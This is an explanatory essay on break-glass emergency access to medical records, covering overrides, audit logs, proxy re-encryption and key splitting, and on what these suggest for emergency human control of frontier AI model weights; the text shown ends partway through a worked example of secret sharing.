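# Break-glass emergency access with a trusted party: what medical records suggest for the privileged controls of AI systems

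## What is break-glass access, and why compare hospitals with AI developers?

Break-glass access lets someone bypass a protected system's normal access rules in an emergency, provided the system records the override and somebody can review it afterwards. Hospitals are its best-known users. Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues explain in *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (2018) that the name comes from the glass around a fire alarm. They point out that many people who guard their medical history would want it opened if their life depended on it.

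Suppose an ambulance brings an unconscious woman to an emergency department. The doctor on duty needs to know whether she has drug allergies or takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting and makes bleeding harder to stop. Her electronic record probably holds both answers, but the rules on who may open which records keep him out, perhaps because he has never treated her or because she asked for the record to stay closed. An emergency may also happen far from the patient's home and usual doctors, as Al Amin, Shah and colleagues note in *Did You Break the Glass Properly?* (2025).

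If the woman did ask for her record to stay closed, she made a consent directive, which is a patient's recorded instruction about who may see which parts of a medical record. In Ontario, where a provincial agency runs a shared electronic record, a clinician who encounters a directive sees a notice that the record is blocked. The clinician may override the block in certain circumstances, according to Ontario Health's *Managing Access to Your Electronic Health Record*. Australia's rules cover a case almost exactly like that of the woman in the ambulance. *Emergency access to your My Health Record*, a guide from the national privacy regulator (OAIC), uses an unconscious patient as its example of when a provider may read a record without consent.

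Overrides vary greatly in scope, meaning how much of the record they open. The Australian override lifts all of the patient's restrictions for five days and excludes only her private notes and the documents she has had removed. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (Parrish, 2026) proposes a far narrower override. Patients would carry a card, and a responder who broke the glass would typically see allergies, current medications, emergency contacts and whether the patient has left instructions about end-of-life treatment.

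Break-glass access also relies on an audit log and after-the-fact review. The audit log records who opened what, when and for what stated reason. In the review, which takes place once the emergency is over, a person checks whether the override was justified. Ordinary access rules require permission first, whereas break-glass access lets the clinician open the record before that check. The patient's protection therefore depends heavily on the review, since a log that nobody reads provides very little.

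People also use the term more loosely. An early white paper, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), describes a technical failure in which an operator needs a scanner or an information system and the normal login does not work. In the United States, certified record software must let an identified set of users in during an emergency. The government's guide to that rule, *Emergency access* (2024), leaves "emergency" undefined and extends it to ordinary care in which timely access becomes critical. Some hospitals also require a break-glass step to open their own employees' charts, even when there is no emergency. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes a step in which the user authenticates again and gives a specific business reason. A count of break-glass events may therefore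 measure different things at different hospitals.

### Two designs under one name

In the common hospital design, a clinician declares an emergency, gives a reason and opens the record without needing anyone else's approval at that moment. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of ways to spot risky behaviour by hospital staff, uses "break-the-glass" and "self-authorization" as two names for this mechanism and reports that most electronic record systems have it. The design works because the record system can already read the data, so the override only has to suspend the software rule that blocks access.

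Encryption can take that option away. If a server holds only a scrambled version of a patient's files, a doctor can't read them by overriding an access rule, even in an emergency. The doctor needs a key, so someone must hold the means of opening the files before the emergency happens. This is the trusted party, a person or body that can open a protected system in an emergency without the owner's agreement at that moment. Key escrow means leaving a decryption key, or parts of one, with a trusted party for later use under set conditions.

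The proposals differ over who should do this job. *Patient-centric health data sovereignty* (Rodrigues, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) gives it to a government body, which receives the means to open each file when the patient uploads it. In *Security Privacy and Policy for Cryptographic Based Electronic Medical Information System*, the doctor scans a comatose patient's fingerprint, signs it electronically and sends it to a national health insurance bureau, which checks the signature and returns the record. *Self-Sovereign Identity for Consented and Content-Based Access to Medical Records using Blockchain* (2024) uses the hospital's own emergency server, which changes the access policy for the doctor and reports the event to a shared ledger so that an auditor can later judge whether the access was abusive. *A Survey on Privacy of Health Data Lifecycle* (2023) describes proposals that avoid trusting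 a single holder by using threshold schemes, which split a key among several holders and require at least a set number of them to use it together.

In the design by Rodrigues and colleagues, the government body has what security engineers call standing access, meaning access at all times, not only in emergencies. The cryptography does not check whether the patient is unconscious, so whether the body waits until then depends on its own good conduct and on whoever supervises it.

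The designs overlap a little in practice. A public agency runs Ontario's shared record and audits the overrides, according to Ontario Health's *Electronic Health Record Consent Directive and Consent Override Policy* (2026). But the clinician's side still decides whether there is an emergency. Al Amin and colleagues propose an intermediate arrangement in which a senior colleague must approve the request before the record opens. This adds a second person's judgement, but requires that person to be available.

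Nearly all the evidence from working hospitals concerns clinicians who authorise their own emergency access. Access through a trusted party is mostly a research proposal. Rodrigues and colleagues built a prototype and measured how fast it opened files of one and ten megabytes on a free tier of Microsoft's cloud service. They did not test the harder question of how an office would behave over ten years if it could open everyone's files. This gap makes it harder to draw lessons from medicine, because an outside body with emergency powers over an AI system would be much more like the trusted party than the clinician.

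### What there is to lock in an AI system

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called model weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes model weights as the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them closed, on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests and receive answers without access to the weights. Closed models are more capable on average, and they include many of the "frontier" models, the most advanced of their day.

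Weights are unusually easy to steal whole. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they can exist as a single digital artifact, while the know-how behind a model is spread across source code, messages and people's heads. Anyone who copies that artifact and has suitable hardware can run the model. A closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a thief could run it without the developer's safeguards. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

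The privileged controls of an AI system are the administrative powers to stop it, restore access to it, inspect it, change it or copy its weights. Customers have none of these powers, and few employees need them all. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft meant to defend against the most capable state attackers. It lists the work that requires direct access to weights: training a model, running it, fine-tuning it (giving it further, narrower training) and studying its internal mechanisms. It would confine this work to isolated systems and require two authorised people to approve operations on the weights.

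Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that the consequences of access depend on its kind and on who has it. They distinguish sampling a model's answers from inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying the model. In an emergency, it is more useful to distinguish between the five privileged actions, because they differ greatly in how reversible they are.

Stopping a model means shutting it down or cutting its users off. The weights remain in storage, so the developer can usually start it again. In a large-scale example, DW reported that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, including access by the company's own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that by 1 July the government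 had lifted its restrictions and global access to one of the two, Fable 5, was back. The stop was reversible, but people who relied on the models had to manage without them and could not recover the lost time.

Restoring access means letting the rightful operators back in, for example after a login service has failed or the only administrator with the right credentials has disappeared. It is the AI counterpart of the equipment makers' problem in 2004. New credentials are easy to cancel, but cancelling them does not undo what their holder has already done. An impostor who was let in as the rightful operator could have taken any of the other four actions.

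Inspecting a model is the closest match to what the emergency doctor does. An inspector might read the model's logs, test it away from customers or examine the computation inside it. This can leave the model unchanged, but the inspector remembers what they learned, as a doctor remembers a diagnosis. RAND warns that some valuable design knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. For medical data, *A Survey on Privacy of Health Data Lifecycle* suggests techniques that would verifiably destroy the emergency staff's access once the emergency ends. Those techniques could cut off access to files, but they wouldn't erase what people remember.

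A change to a model might be further training, an edit to the weights or the removal of a safeguard. Operators can undo it if they kept an intact earlier version and know which version that is. Restoring that version does not reverse what the altered model already wrote or did.

Copying is the action that nobody can reverse. Writing about open release, Kembery and colleagues stress that a public, downloadable model cannot be retracted, and that one poor decision anywhere can create a risk everywhere, indefinitely. A single private copy is a smaller leak, but the developer is no more able to recall it, because the holder can delete one file in front of witnesses and still have another. An override that allows copying therefore needs to be right the first time, since punishing the person who made the copy after a review does not bring it back.

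### The same difficulty in both places

Access controls strict enough for ordinary use can cause harm in an emergency, but a way to override them can be abused at other times. Hospitals know the harm that controls without an override can cause. Ontario Health warns patients that some providers have no technical means of overriding a consent directive, which a patient can use to block access to her record for privacy. Those providers may be unable to see the blocked information even when somebody faces a significant risk of serious bodily harm, including when a doctor needs it to save the patient's own life.

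Two-person approval could fail in a similar way at an AI developer. A model might begin to cause damage at three in the morning, while one of the two people who must approve an intervention is on a plane. The requirement is justified because it stops a lone employee from stealing the weights. But alongside their own two-person requirement, Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a caution from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that organisations should consider the risk of such rules where public safety calls for an immediate response.

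Parrish gives a reason to be wary of the obvious remedy, an emergency route. American states built prescription databases to help prescribers, and in nearly half of the states the police can now search them without a warrant or subpoena. Parrish fears that break-glass access could likewise become an exception that brings back the central access patients had escaped. An emergency power to copy a model's weights raises much the same worry, though it would attract different people, including thieves and foreign intelligence services. A developer can't avoid the difficulty just by tightening every rule, because Kembery and colleagues identify drawbacks to that too, including delayed safety research and too much power held by too few people.

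Hospitals have worked on break-glass access since at least 2004, and AI developers can learn from their policies, logs and audits. But hospitals deal with patients, who have a right to refuse, and developers do not treat AI systems as having that right. Could the hospital model of an emergency override, an audit log and a later review, perhaps with a trusted party holding the key, govern emergency human access to the weights and controls of frontier AI systems?

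## How does an emergency override of a medical record work?

Most hospital software uses role-based access control to limit what doctors can see. The hospital gives each user a role, such as nurse, cardiologist or records clerk, and attaches permissions to that role. In its standard form, the software can only grant or deny a request. Neither option works well when a doctor needs to see the restricted record of an unconscious patient. The patient may die if the doctor is denied access, but giving every doctor in the hospital permanent access would make her restriction meaningless.

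Emergency access is a well-known problem for role-based access control. De Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva (2018), in *Health Information System Role-Based Access Control Current Security Trends and Challenges*, reviewed 20 papers on its use in health systems. Seventeen advocated adapting it, and emergency access was among the main limitations they raised. A Norwegian doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), attributes the difficulty to the nature of care, which is often unpredictable and poorly suited to strict rules.

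Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added a third response to granting or denying a request, in which the software refuses but offers the user the chance to break the glass. They were introducing it at a healthcare institution in Portugal, where the law limits access to genetic information to a small group of professionals. Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, worked out the mechanism in detail.

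A full override has eight steps. The software refuses the request, warns the clinician, records the clinician's reason, opens the record for a limited time, logs the event and alerts somebody. A person then reviews the override, and the clinician faces a sanction if it was unjustified.

### From refusal to sanction

Although the doctor will get past the refusal within a minute, it marks where ordinary access stops, so an override stands out in the log from routine reads. It also stops people who have no right to override. Ferreira built a prototype that used confidential student files at the University of Nottingham as a stand-in for patient records. A professor could open a confidential file directly, a lecturer could break the glass, and a student was denied access with no option to override.

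The warning tells the doctor that he is about to exceed his normal permissions. This prevents accidents, such as opening the wrong chart, and makes it hard for him to plead ignorance later. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) recommends that the warning explain which action is forbidden, why, and what could go wrong if the user proceeds. The paper notes that even experienced users cannot always tell which actions are justifiable. A user who confirms the override accepts responsibility for any misuse.

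The warning itself slightly reduces privacy. To offer an override, the software has to reveal that something is hidden, and some patients don't want even that known. But without the warning, clinicians would not know when an override might help, so they would either never use it or use it every time, just in case.

A reviewer can check the doctor's stated reason. If the doctor writes that the patient is unconscious and he needs her medication list, the reviewer can compare that with the admission record. Someone snooping on a neighbour has to enter a false reason under their own name. A determined liar will still do so, but a false statement is easier to prove than a bad motive.

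Emergency access should be temporary. In Ferreira's model, each protected permission has a switch that is normally off. Breaking the glass turns it on, and the doctor's original request succeeds. Her example policy turns the switch off again after 30 minutes, so a colleague who tries to open the same record the next day has to break the glass again. An administrator could also have the switch reset after three accesses, or have a named person reset it.

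The administrator also decides how much access one override gives. A switch can cover one role reading one record for half an hour. It can also cover every role and every kind of action on that record for a whole day, so that once one person breaks the glass, everyone else with a break-glass permission on the record gets access too. Ferreira compares this broader setting to a hotel fire door. It would suit a resuscitation team, whose members should not each have to type a reason. But since only one of them gives a reason, the policy needs to log the others separately, as Ferreira's does.

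Ferreira treats the log entry and the alert as obligations, which the software must carry out as part of granting access. In her design, the software does both before the doctor gets back to the record, so he can't read it first and then disconnect to avoid being logged. The log prevents him from later denying what he did. The alert is there in case nobody opens the log, and in her prototype it is an email to a manager. She also describes a British National Health Service scheme in which patients can seal parts of their records. Breaking a seal triggers an email alert, and a privacy officer investigates whether the clinician had good cause.

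Brucker and Petritsch say that the software must deny access if it can't carry out an obligation, such as sending an alert. This helps prevent abuse, because otherwise an attacker could disable the alert and go ahead. But in an emergency department, it also means that a broken mail server could keep a dying patient's record closed. A hospital would do better to make only the log entry a condition of access and let a failed alert go out late.

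The review and the sanction come too late to protect this patient's privacy, but they are meant to deter the next person who considers an unjustified override. Ferreira stresses that the model needs a responsible person who is told, immediately or weekly, who broke the glass, examines their reasons, and demands further justification or pursues disciplinary measures when a reason is too weak. She expects staff who know this to limit themselves to justified overrides, though the software cannot guarantee that they will. Reviews can also show that the ordinary rule is wrong. If the same team breaks the glass every night for the same good reason, the hospital should change the rule.

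All of this assumes that the doctor can log in. In Ferreira's model, a failed login ends the request, and the doctor has no option to override. Brucker and Petritsch summarise the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's method for handling login failures. The hospital creates emergency accounts in advance and puts the details on a printed page or a smart card, which staff might keep in a glass cabinet. It watches for any use of the accounts and cleans up afterwards. Such a card could work when the login service is down, but someone could lose or steal it, and the log of a shared account shows much less about who used it. An organisation worried about both failed logins and missing permissions needs emergency accounts as well as an override for users who are logged in.

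### What US rules require

American law requires hospitals to have some way to reach electronic patient records in an emergency. The requirement comes from the Security Rule for electronic records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on health privacy. The rule's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, published in the eCFR, requires organisations to establish "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". It also requires a unique identity for every user and mechanisms that record and examine system activity. Automatic logoff is only "addressable", which leaves an organisation some room to choose a reasonable alternative.

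The rule requires a result without specifying how to achieve it, and it doesn't require a warning, stated reason, time limit or alert. A hospital could comply with smart cards in a cabinet or with Ferreira's software. The section doesn't define an emergency either, so a procedure for power cuts seems to fit the wording as well as one for unconscious patients. The word "necessary" is the only limit on how much information the procedure may open. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security and Privacy* (2021) covers administrative safeguards separately, in § 164.308, which requires organisations to review activity records regularly and to sanction staff who break security policy.

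HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers a case closer to that of the woman who asked for her record to stay closed. A hospital may agree with a patient to restrict the use of her information. According to the eCFR, the hospital may still use the restricted information if she needs emergency treatment, but only if the information is needed to provide that treatment. It may also give the information to another provider for the same purpose, but it must ask that provider not to use or disclose it further.

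A technical standard supplies the detail missing from HIPAA. HL7, an organisation that writes standards for health data, publishes a model of the functions a record system should have. Its *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* requires the system to audit every successful override. Each entry must record the organisation, system, network address, event, date and time, and rationale. It must also identify the user "if known", a qualification that would suit a shared emergency account. Because the function covers successful overrides, it would not by itself capture a clinician who read the warning and turned back. Records of those cases would help a reviewer see whether the warning deters anyone.

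Requirements for medical record software are loosening. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), from the federal office that runs the software's certification programme, would drop the emergency access criterion, along with those for auditable events, audit reports and automatic time-outs. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed and revised requirements to cut developers' costs. HIPAA's duty falls on the hospital regardless of certification, so a hospital would still need an emergency procedure even if its software no longer had to include one.

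### Allow now, undo later

The idea of allowing access first and judging it afterwards comes from outside medicine. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, set it out for ordinary office computers and called it optimistic security. Conventional access control is pessimistic because it treats every request as dangerous unless an administrator has approved it in advance. Povey pointed out that designers rarely consider the harm that refusing access can do. In one example, an employee with a deadline arrives early, finds that somebody has changed the printer settings, and cannot find the administrator. The employee could repair the settings but does not have permission to change them.

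Povey sorted actions into three classes. Legitimate actions are those the rules already allow, and dangerous actions are those the system must always block. Questionable actions need privileges the user doesn't normally have, but may still be proper. An optimistic system allows questionable actions, records them and lets an administrator decide later whether they were reasonable. Breaking the glass on a patient's record is a questionable action in this sense.

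The scheme assumes that users are generally trustworthy, that they seldom need questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair any resulting damage. Povey made the last assumption a formal condition. The system may run a questionable action only if somebody has certified a compensating action for it, which is a second operation that returns any altered data to a valid state. The system must also keep an append-only log, which users can add to but not edit, with enough detail to reconstruct and reverse the action.

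Povey built a working version for the Solaris operating system. Before a user changed a file, the program saved a copy in a protected area. At the end of the session, it worked out the differences between the copy and the changed file, which an administrator could later use to undo the changes. If the space used for these records passed a set limit, the program aborted the session and reversed its changes, because a user could otherwise have avoided being logged by deliberately filling the disk.

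Disclosing a secret does not meet Povey's condition, because the condition protects the correctness of data, not its secrecy. Povey took the framework from Clark and Wilson, who had argued that military systems mainly try to prevent disclosure, whereas commercial systems mainly try to keep data correct. Optimistic security guarantees correctness. When a doctor reads about a patient's HIV test, the record stays valid and there are no changes to reverse, but the doctor still knows about the test.

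Under Povey's condition, altering a prescription is acceptable if somebody restores it before a pharmacist acts on it, but reading a record is not, even though reading usually looks like the much milder intrusion. Povey suggested health care as a setting where it may be better to allow access and "clean up the mess later". That works for what clinicians write into a record, but much less well for what they read.

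Povey found that an administrator might not be able to fully undo some actions in the prototype. If a user loosens the protection on the computer's password file for ten minutes, the administrator can tighten it again but can never be sure what the user did in the meantime. Povey also saw no clear way to undo messages sent over a network. In both cases, the effects may have spread beyond what the administrator controls.

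One could stretch the idea of compensation to cover leaked secrets. This works well for some, such as passwords, because changing a password makes the leaked one worthless, but a patient can't change her diagnosis. The HIPAA request not to pass information on may limit how far it spreads, and a sanction may deter the next person, but neither makes the diagnosis secret again. Stolen model weights are more like a diagnosis than a password in this respect.

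Hospitals still allow emergency reading for a good reason. The patient's death would also be irreversible, which is a different justification from Povey's. When a doctor breaks the glass, the hospital accepts a permanent loss of privacy to lower the risk of a much worse permanent harm. The argument is strong only where delay threatens something that grave and the information could help. Anyone who wanted to justify an emergency copy of model weights would have to name a comparable harm and explain why a reversible step, such as stopping the model, would not prevent it.

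### Opening less of the record

If nobody can take a disclosure back, the amount disclosed matters a great deal. An emergency account tends to open everything its role can reach. Brucker and Petritsch wanted finer control, which they defined by comparing policies. A policy p refines a policy p′, written p ⊑ p′, if p′ allows everything p allows, so p is at least as strict as p′. An emergency level is any other policy that the regular policy refines, which means it allows everything the regular policy does and something more.

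A hospital can prepare several levels of emergency access and keep them switched off. A separate rule sets who may switch them on, so one person can declare the emergency and another can open the record. When a request arrives, the software tries the regular policy and then the active levels, from strictest to least strict, and stops at the first one that permits the request. The clinician therefore gets access under a policy as close to normal as possible, with any obligations the hospital has attached to it. In one example, only the patient may normally change or delete her record. The emergency permission lets every user read it, for instance to check her medication, but still lets nobody else alter it. During a major disaster, a hospital could activate a level that skips the confirmation screen.

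Activating a level never takes away anyone's rights. Brucker and Petritsch regard this as essential in health care, but they note that some applications need an emergency mode in which people can do less, and they sketch a set of stricter policies for it. A developer that suspected somebody was stealing its weights would probably want a stricter mode first.

Emergency levels limit the kind of action a user can take, but they don't by themselves take account of what is wrong with the patient. A level that lets every user read every record is still very broad. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a more recent design, the most tightly limited, in which the patient's condition determines which parts of her history the doctor sees.

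The doctor logs in, connects monitoring devices to the patient and takes a biometric reading, which the software uses to find the patient's record. The devices send in measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The software applies a fixed test to these measurements for each emergency it covers. The patient's emergency state consists of every emergency whose test the measurements pass, and it may include more than one.

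A relevance map then turns that state into a scope. Muslim and Grégoire write the map as G = (S, L, E). S is the set of possible emergencies, such as cardiac arrest or hypoxia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen. L is the set of labels that episodes of care carry in the record, such as "Stroke" or "Trauma". E is a set of links between the two, a subset of S × L. If the pair (s, l) is in E, then emergency s opens episodes with label l. Writing S_em for the emergencies the patient actually has, the scope is

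L_em = { l ∈ L : (s, l) ∈ E for some s ∈ S_em }.

If the map linked hypoxia to two labels, "Asthma" and "Anaphylaxis", the software would open the records of asthma admissions for a patient with low oxygen. Her fertility treatment records would stay closed unless they also carried one of those labels. If she also met the test for cardiac arrest, the software would add the labels linked to cardiac arrest.

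The software sends the result to an outside body, the Emergency Authorization Authority, which returns a digitally signed token. The token names the doctor, the patient and the permitted labels, and it expires after a set period. The record system releases only episodes that carry at least one permitted label, and it logs the token's use. The doctor receives a short clinical brief assembled from those episodes.

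This improves the eight steps in two ways. First, measurements replace the typed reason, so a snooper has to produce convincing vital signs for the right patient. Second, the same measurements and the same map always give the same scope, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation instead of weighing a doctor's explanation. The outside authority still has to rely on the hospital's software to establish that the patient's heart had stopped, because it receives only the inferred emergency and a digest of the measurements. The digest would expose later tampering but does not reveal the values.

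The design also ignores consent directives when it works out the scope. Muslim and Grégoire present this as a safety property, because no restrictive or out-of-date instruction can then block urgent care, but it means that a patient cannot keep anything out of the brief. The filter works on whole episodes, so one permitted label releases an episode even if the same admission also dealt with something the patient would much rather hide.

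Tests of the filter used artificial records of 500 and 1,000 elements and covered six kinds of emergency. The table shows how many elements the software disclosed, with the share of the record in brackets.

| Emergency | Record of 500 | Record of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 110 (22.0%) | 145 (14.5%) |
| Cardiac arrest | 84 (16.8%) | 116 (11.6%) |
| Hypoxia | 100 (20.0%) | 146 (14.6%) |
| Anaphylaxis | 73 (14.6%) | 89 (8.9%) |
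| Stroke | 85 (17.0%) | 114 (11.4%) |
| Hypoglycaemia | 35 (7.0%) | 45 (4.5%) |

These are large reductions compared with an override that opens everything, since 78% of the record stayed closed even in the worst case. Muslim and Grégoire also treat the lower percentages for the longer record as a sign that the method scales well. I would put little weight on that, because the trauma record doubled in length while the disclosed part grew by only 35 elements, which reflects how they generated and labelled the artificial records. A real patient's second 500 entries might be full of injuries. Muslim and Grégoire also say that results could vary with actual clinical records.

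A more serious gap is that the simulation counted the withheld elements but did not test whether anybody needed them. No clinician used one of these briefs to treat a real or simulated patient. In the trauma case, the software withheld 390 of 500 elements. If one of them was an anticoagulant prescription, filed under an old heart complaint that the map did not link to trauma, the doctor would not see it and might not suspect that it existed. A low disclosure figure is good for privacy, but it could equally result from a map that leaves out too much.

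The map is also static, which makes its behaviour predictable and easy to audit. Updating it as guidelines change is left to future work, and until somebody revises it, it can't allow for a link that nobody thought of. The measurements have a similar weakness, since the design accepts no other evidence of an emergency. A woman on anticoagulants who has hit her head may have a normal pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level for some time while she bleeds inside the skull. Her doctor would have good grounds for concern but no abnormal measurement to justify access. A hospital could add a wider override as a fallback, with a stated reason and a stricter review, much as Brucker and Petritsch's levels would allow.

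Finally, the arrangement depends on a trusted central record system to check the doctor's token before releasing anything. Muslim and Grégoire acknowledge that they enforce the limits on the doctor's access through software logic rather than encryption, so anyone who controls the record system could read everything in it without a token. Their first proposal for future work is to build the limits into the encryption.

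## How can a trusted party hold emergency access to encrypted records?

Opening an encrypted record requires a key, even if a software rule is waived. An unconscious patient can't hand over her key, so someone else must already hold one when the emergency comes.

The simplest solution is for the patient to give a copy of her key to somebody she trusts. That person could then read everything she can, and she could never be sure of getting every copy back. Rodrigues and colleagues avoid sharing her private key by using proxy re-encryption, in which an intermediary, without reading the data, converts it from a form encrypted for one person into a form another can decrypt.

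### A government office with a key to every file

Proxy re-encryption uses five algorithms:

1. Key generation gives each user a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt data for that user, and a private key, which decrypts it.
2. Re-key generation combines the patient's private key with the recipient's public key. The result is a re-encryption key that works only from this patient to this recipient.
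3. Encryption scrambles the data under the patient's public key.
4. Re-encryption converts the scrambled data into a form meant for the recipient. The intermediary, called the proxy, does this with the re-encryption key.
5. Decryption recovers the original data with the recipient's private key.

In symbols, let c_A be a message m encrypted for patient A, let rk_A→B be the re-encryption key from A to recipient B, and let sk_B be B's private key. Then

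ReEncrypt(c_A, rk_A→B) = c_B, and Decrypt(sk_B, c_B) = m.

The proxy holds rk_A→B but not sk_B, so it can convert the message but can't read it. Some versions of the method also need the recipient's private key in the second step. Rodrigues and colleagues chose Umbral, a version that doesn't need that key, so a patient can prepare access for someone who is offline.

Suppose the woman in the ambulance had uploaded a PDF of her prescriptions a year earlier. The platform's main server, called the resource server, encrypted the file with a new key and stored it with a small "capsule", from which the holder of the right private key can recover the file's key. The server then looked up the government entity that acts as trusted party, generated a re-encryption key from the patient to that entity, and sent it to the proxy. It also created a request from the entity to see the file and marked the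 request as already accepted. A doctor would have had to request the file and wait for her answer.

In an emergency, the entity asks for the file. The resource server sends the capsule to the proxy, which converts it for the entity and sends it back. The resource server checks the signatures on the result and decrypts the file with the entity's private key. Rodrigues and colleagues do not describe how the doctor in the emergency department would reach the entity, or how the entity would pass the file on.

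The cryptography adds very little delay, and each step takes far less time than a phone call to the government entity would. A patient retrieving her own one-megabyte file waited 903 milliseconds on average, while retrieval through the proxy took 1,245. For a ten-megabyte file, the figures were 2,529 and 2,877. The proxy added about a third of a second in both cases because it converts only the capsule, not the file. Generating a re-encryption key took another 869 milliseconds, but for the government entity this happens at upload, well before any emergency.

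### What the office could do on an ordinary day

The design is much weaker as a control on the entity, which has standing access to every file. Rodrigues and colleagues specify no trigger, special log or review for the break-glass procedure. A patient can put an expiry date on an ordinary share or revoke it at any time, but the procedure sets no expiry date for the entity's share. Rodrigues and colleagues say the platform shares records only with the patient's explicit consent. For the entity, however, the software records an acceptance that the patient never gave, and she cannot enter a consent directive against the entity in advance.

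Other designs include a trigger. In *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* (Sasikumar and Karthikeyan, 2023), the emergency team's access depends on a severity score and ends when the emergency is over. The proxy could apply a similar condition, because the entity can't open a file until the proxy has converted the capsule. As designed, the proxy treats the entity's request like any other retrieval, but it could require a reference to a particular emergency, record each request and alert the patient. These measures would help only if the entity did not also control the proxy.

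The resource server is a second weak point. It performs the first encryption and the final decryption, and a request to retrieve a file requires the recipient's private key. An intruder on that server could read files as they passed through. If the intruder also copied the entity's private key during a single emergency, they could open every patient's files, since the proxy already holds the matching re-encryption keys. Rodrigues and colleagues correctly point out that leaked capsules, re-encryption keys and encrypted files could not be read on their own, but this does not cover a compromised resource server. They assume that patients trust this server, so patients depend on whoever runs it as well as on the government. Moving the final decryption to the entity's own computer would remove much of this risk.

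### Other ways to arrange the key

Rodrigues and colleagues chose a central entity partly because they saw problems in earlier proposals. One of these, by Au and colleagues (2017), uses attribute-based encryption. Each encrypted file carries a policy, such as "cardiologist at this hospital", and a key opens the file only if its holder's attributes satisfy the policy. Au and colleagues added the emergency department to the policy of every record. Rodrigues and colleagues object that such keys are hard to manage and that an emergency usually calls for an exception to the policy, which these systems handle badly. *Attribute-based Encryption with Break-glass*, by Brucker, Petritsch and Weber, also identifies the lack of an override as a gap in common attribute-based systems, and it builds a controlled override into one.

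Putting the emergency department in every policy also gives a whole department standing access. That access may be harder to supervise than the government entity's, because a doctor with a suitable key and a copy of the file could decrypt it without asking a proxy, so nobody would be able to log the event.

A 2019 design by Yang and colleagues uses a stored password for emergencies. Rodrigues and colleagues doubt that whoever stores the password can be trusted to keep it secret. A password is cheap and needs no government office, but it works for anyone who learns it. The record system also cannot check whether the password is being used in an emergency or in a family dispute.

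*A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (Romel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) requires two doctors to request emergency access together. Each patient has a smart contract, a small program that runs on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that nobody can edit unnoticed). Both doctors must be on an approved list and sign the same request, which names the record, the time and a code for the reason. The contract checks both signatures and gives the pair access to that one record for two hours. One of them must confirm the access within 24 hours of its expiry and attach a digest of a written justification.

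The second signature makes it harder for one person to snoop, and reviewers can start with the accesses that were never confirmed. But the person who confirms is one of the two who opened the record, so the confirmation amounts to a late statement of reasons, and the hospital would still need an independent review.

A more basic weakness of the two-signature rule is that the contract can't decrypt anything. An institutional "guardian" service, which keeps its keys in tamper-resistant hardware, unwraps the patient's key and wraps it again for the two doctors. The guardian is therefore the real trusted party, and the rule works only if the guardian enforces it. An operator who released a key without going through the contract would leave no entry on the ledger. Even when everyone follows the procedure, the ledger shows who received access but not who read the record, unless the doctor uses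 an optional logging function.

The two-hour limit also does not reliably end a doctor's access. After two hours, the contract stops giving doctors the file's location, but that location is already public, and so is the wrapped key that the doctor's private key opens. A doctor could therefore decrypt the same file a week later, unless somebody had deleted it or replaced it with a version encrypted under a new key. Romel and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality depends on the encryption alone.

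Some designs use the patient's body instead of an outside key holder. *POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2018) proposes this for implants such as pacemakers. A hospital server prepares temporary keys in advance and stores them on the patient's card, encrypted under a key tied to her iris. A first-aider can then gain access offline with the card and a scan of her eye. Fu and colleagues reason that an attacker with physical access to the patient could harm her directly anyway.

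This argument is convincing for a pacemaker but much less so for a medical record. A husband who would never injure his wife might still press her finger to a scanner while she slept. In *Ensuring patients' privacy in a cryptographic-based electronic health records using bio-cryptography*, Omotosho, Emuoyibofarhe and Meinel (2017) bind record keys to a fingerprint or iris and report that their system accepted no impostors. That result doesn't cover the husband, because the finger he scans is really his wife's. They limit what a requester can see by dividing the record into basic, confidential and emergency parts, based on 250 questionnaires distributed in 17 Nigerian hospitals.

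### Splitting the key

The government entity and the guardian service share a weakness, since each can open everything alone. A threshold scheme removes it by requiring at least k of the n holders to act together to use the key. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes the standard method, which uses only school algebra. Three points determine a parabola, so one can hide a secret in a parabola and give each of five people one point on the curve, and any three of them can then recover the secret.

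Suppose the secret is 42. The dealer picks two random numbers, 5 and 2, and forms f(x) = 42 + 5x + 2x². The five holders receive f(1) = 49, f(2) = 60, f(3) = 75, f(4) = 94 and f(5) = 117. The first three can combine their values to recover the secret: 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. The first two know only that f(1) = 49 and f(2) = 60, and for any secret they might guess, some parabola fits both values. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime, so two holders can learn nothing about the secret from their values.

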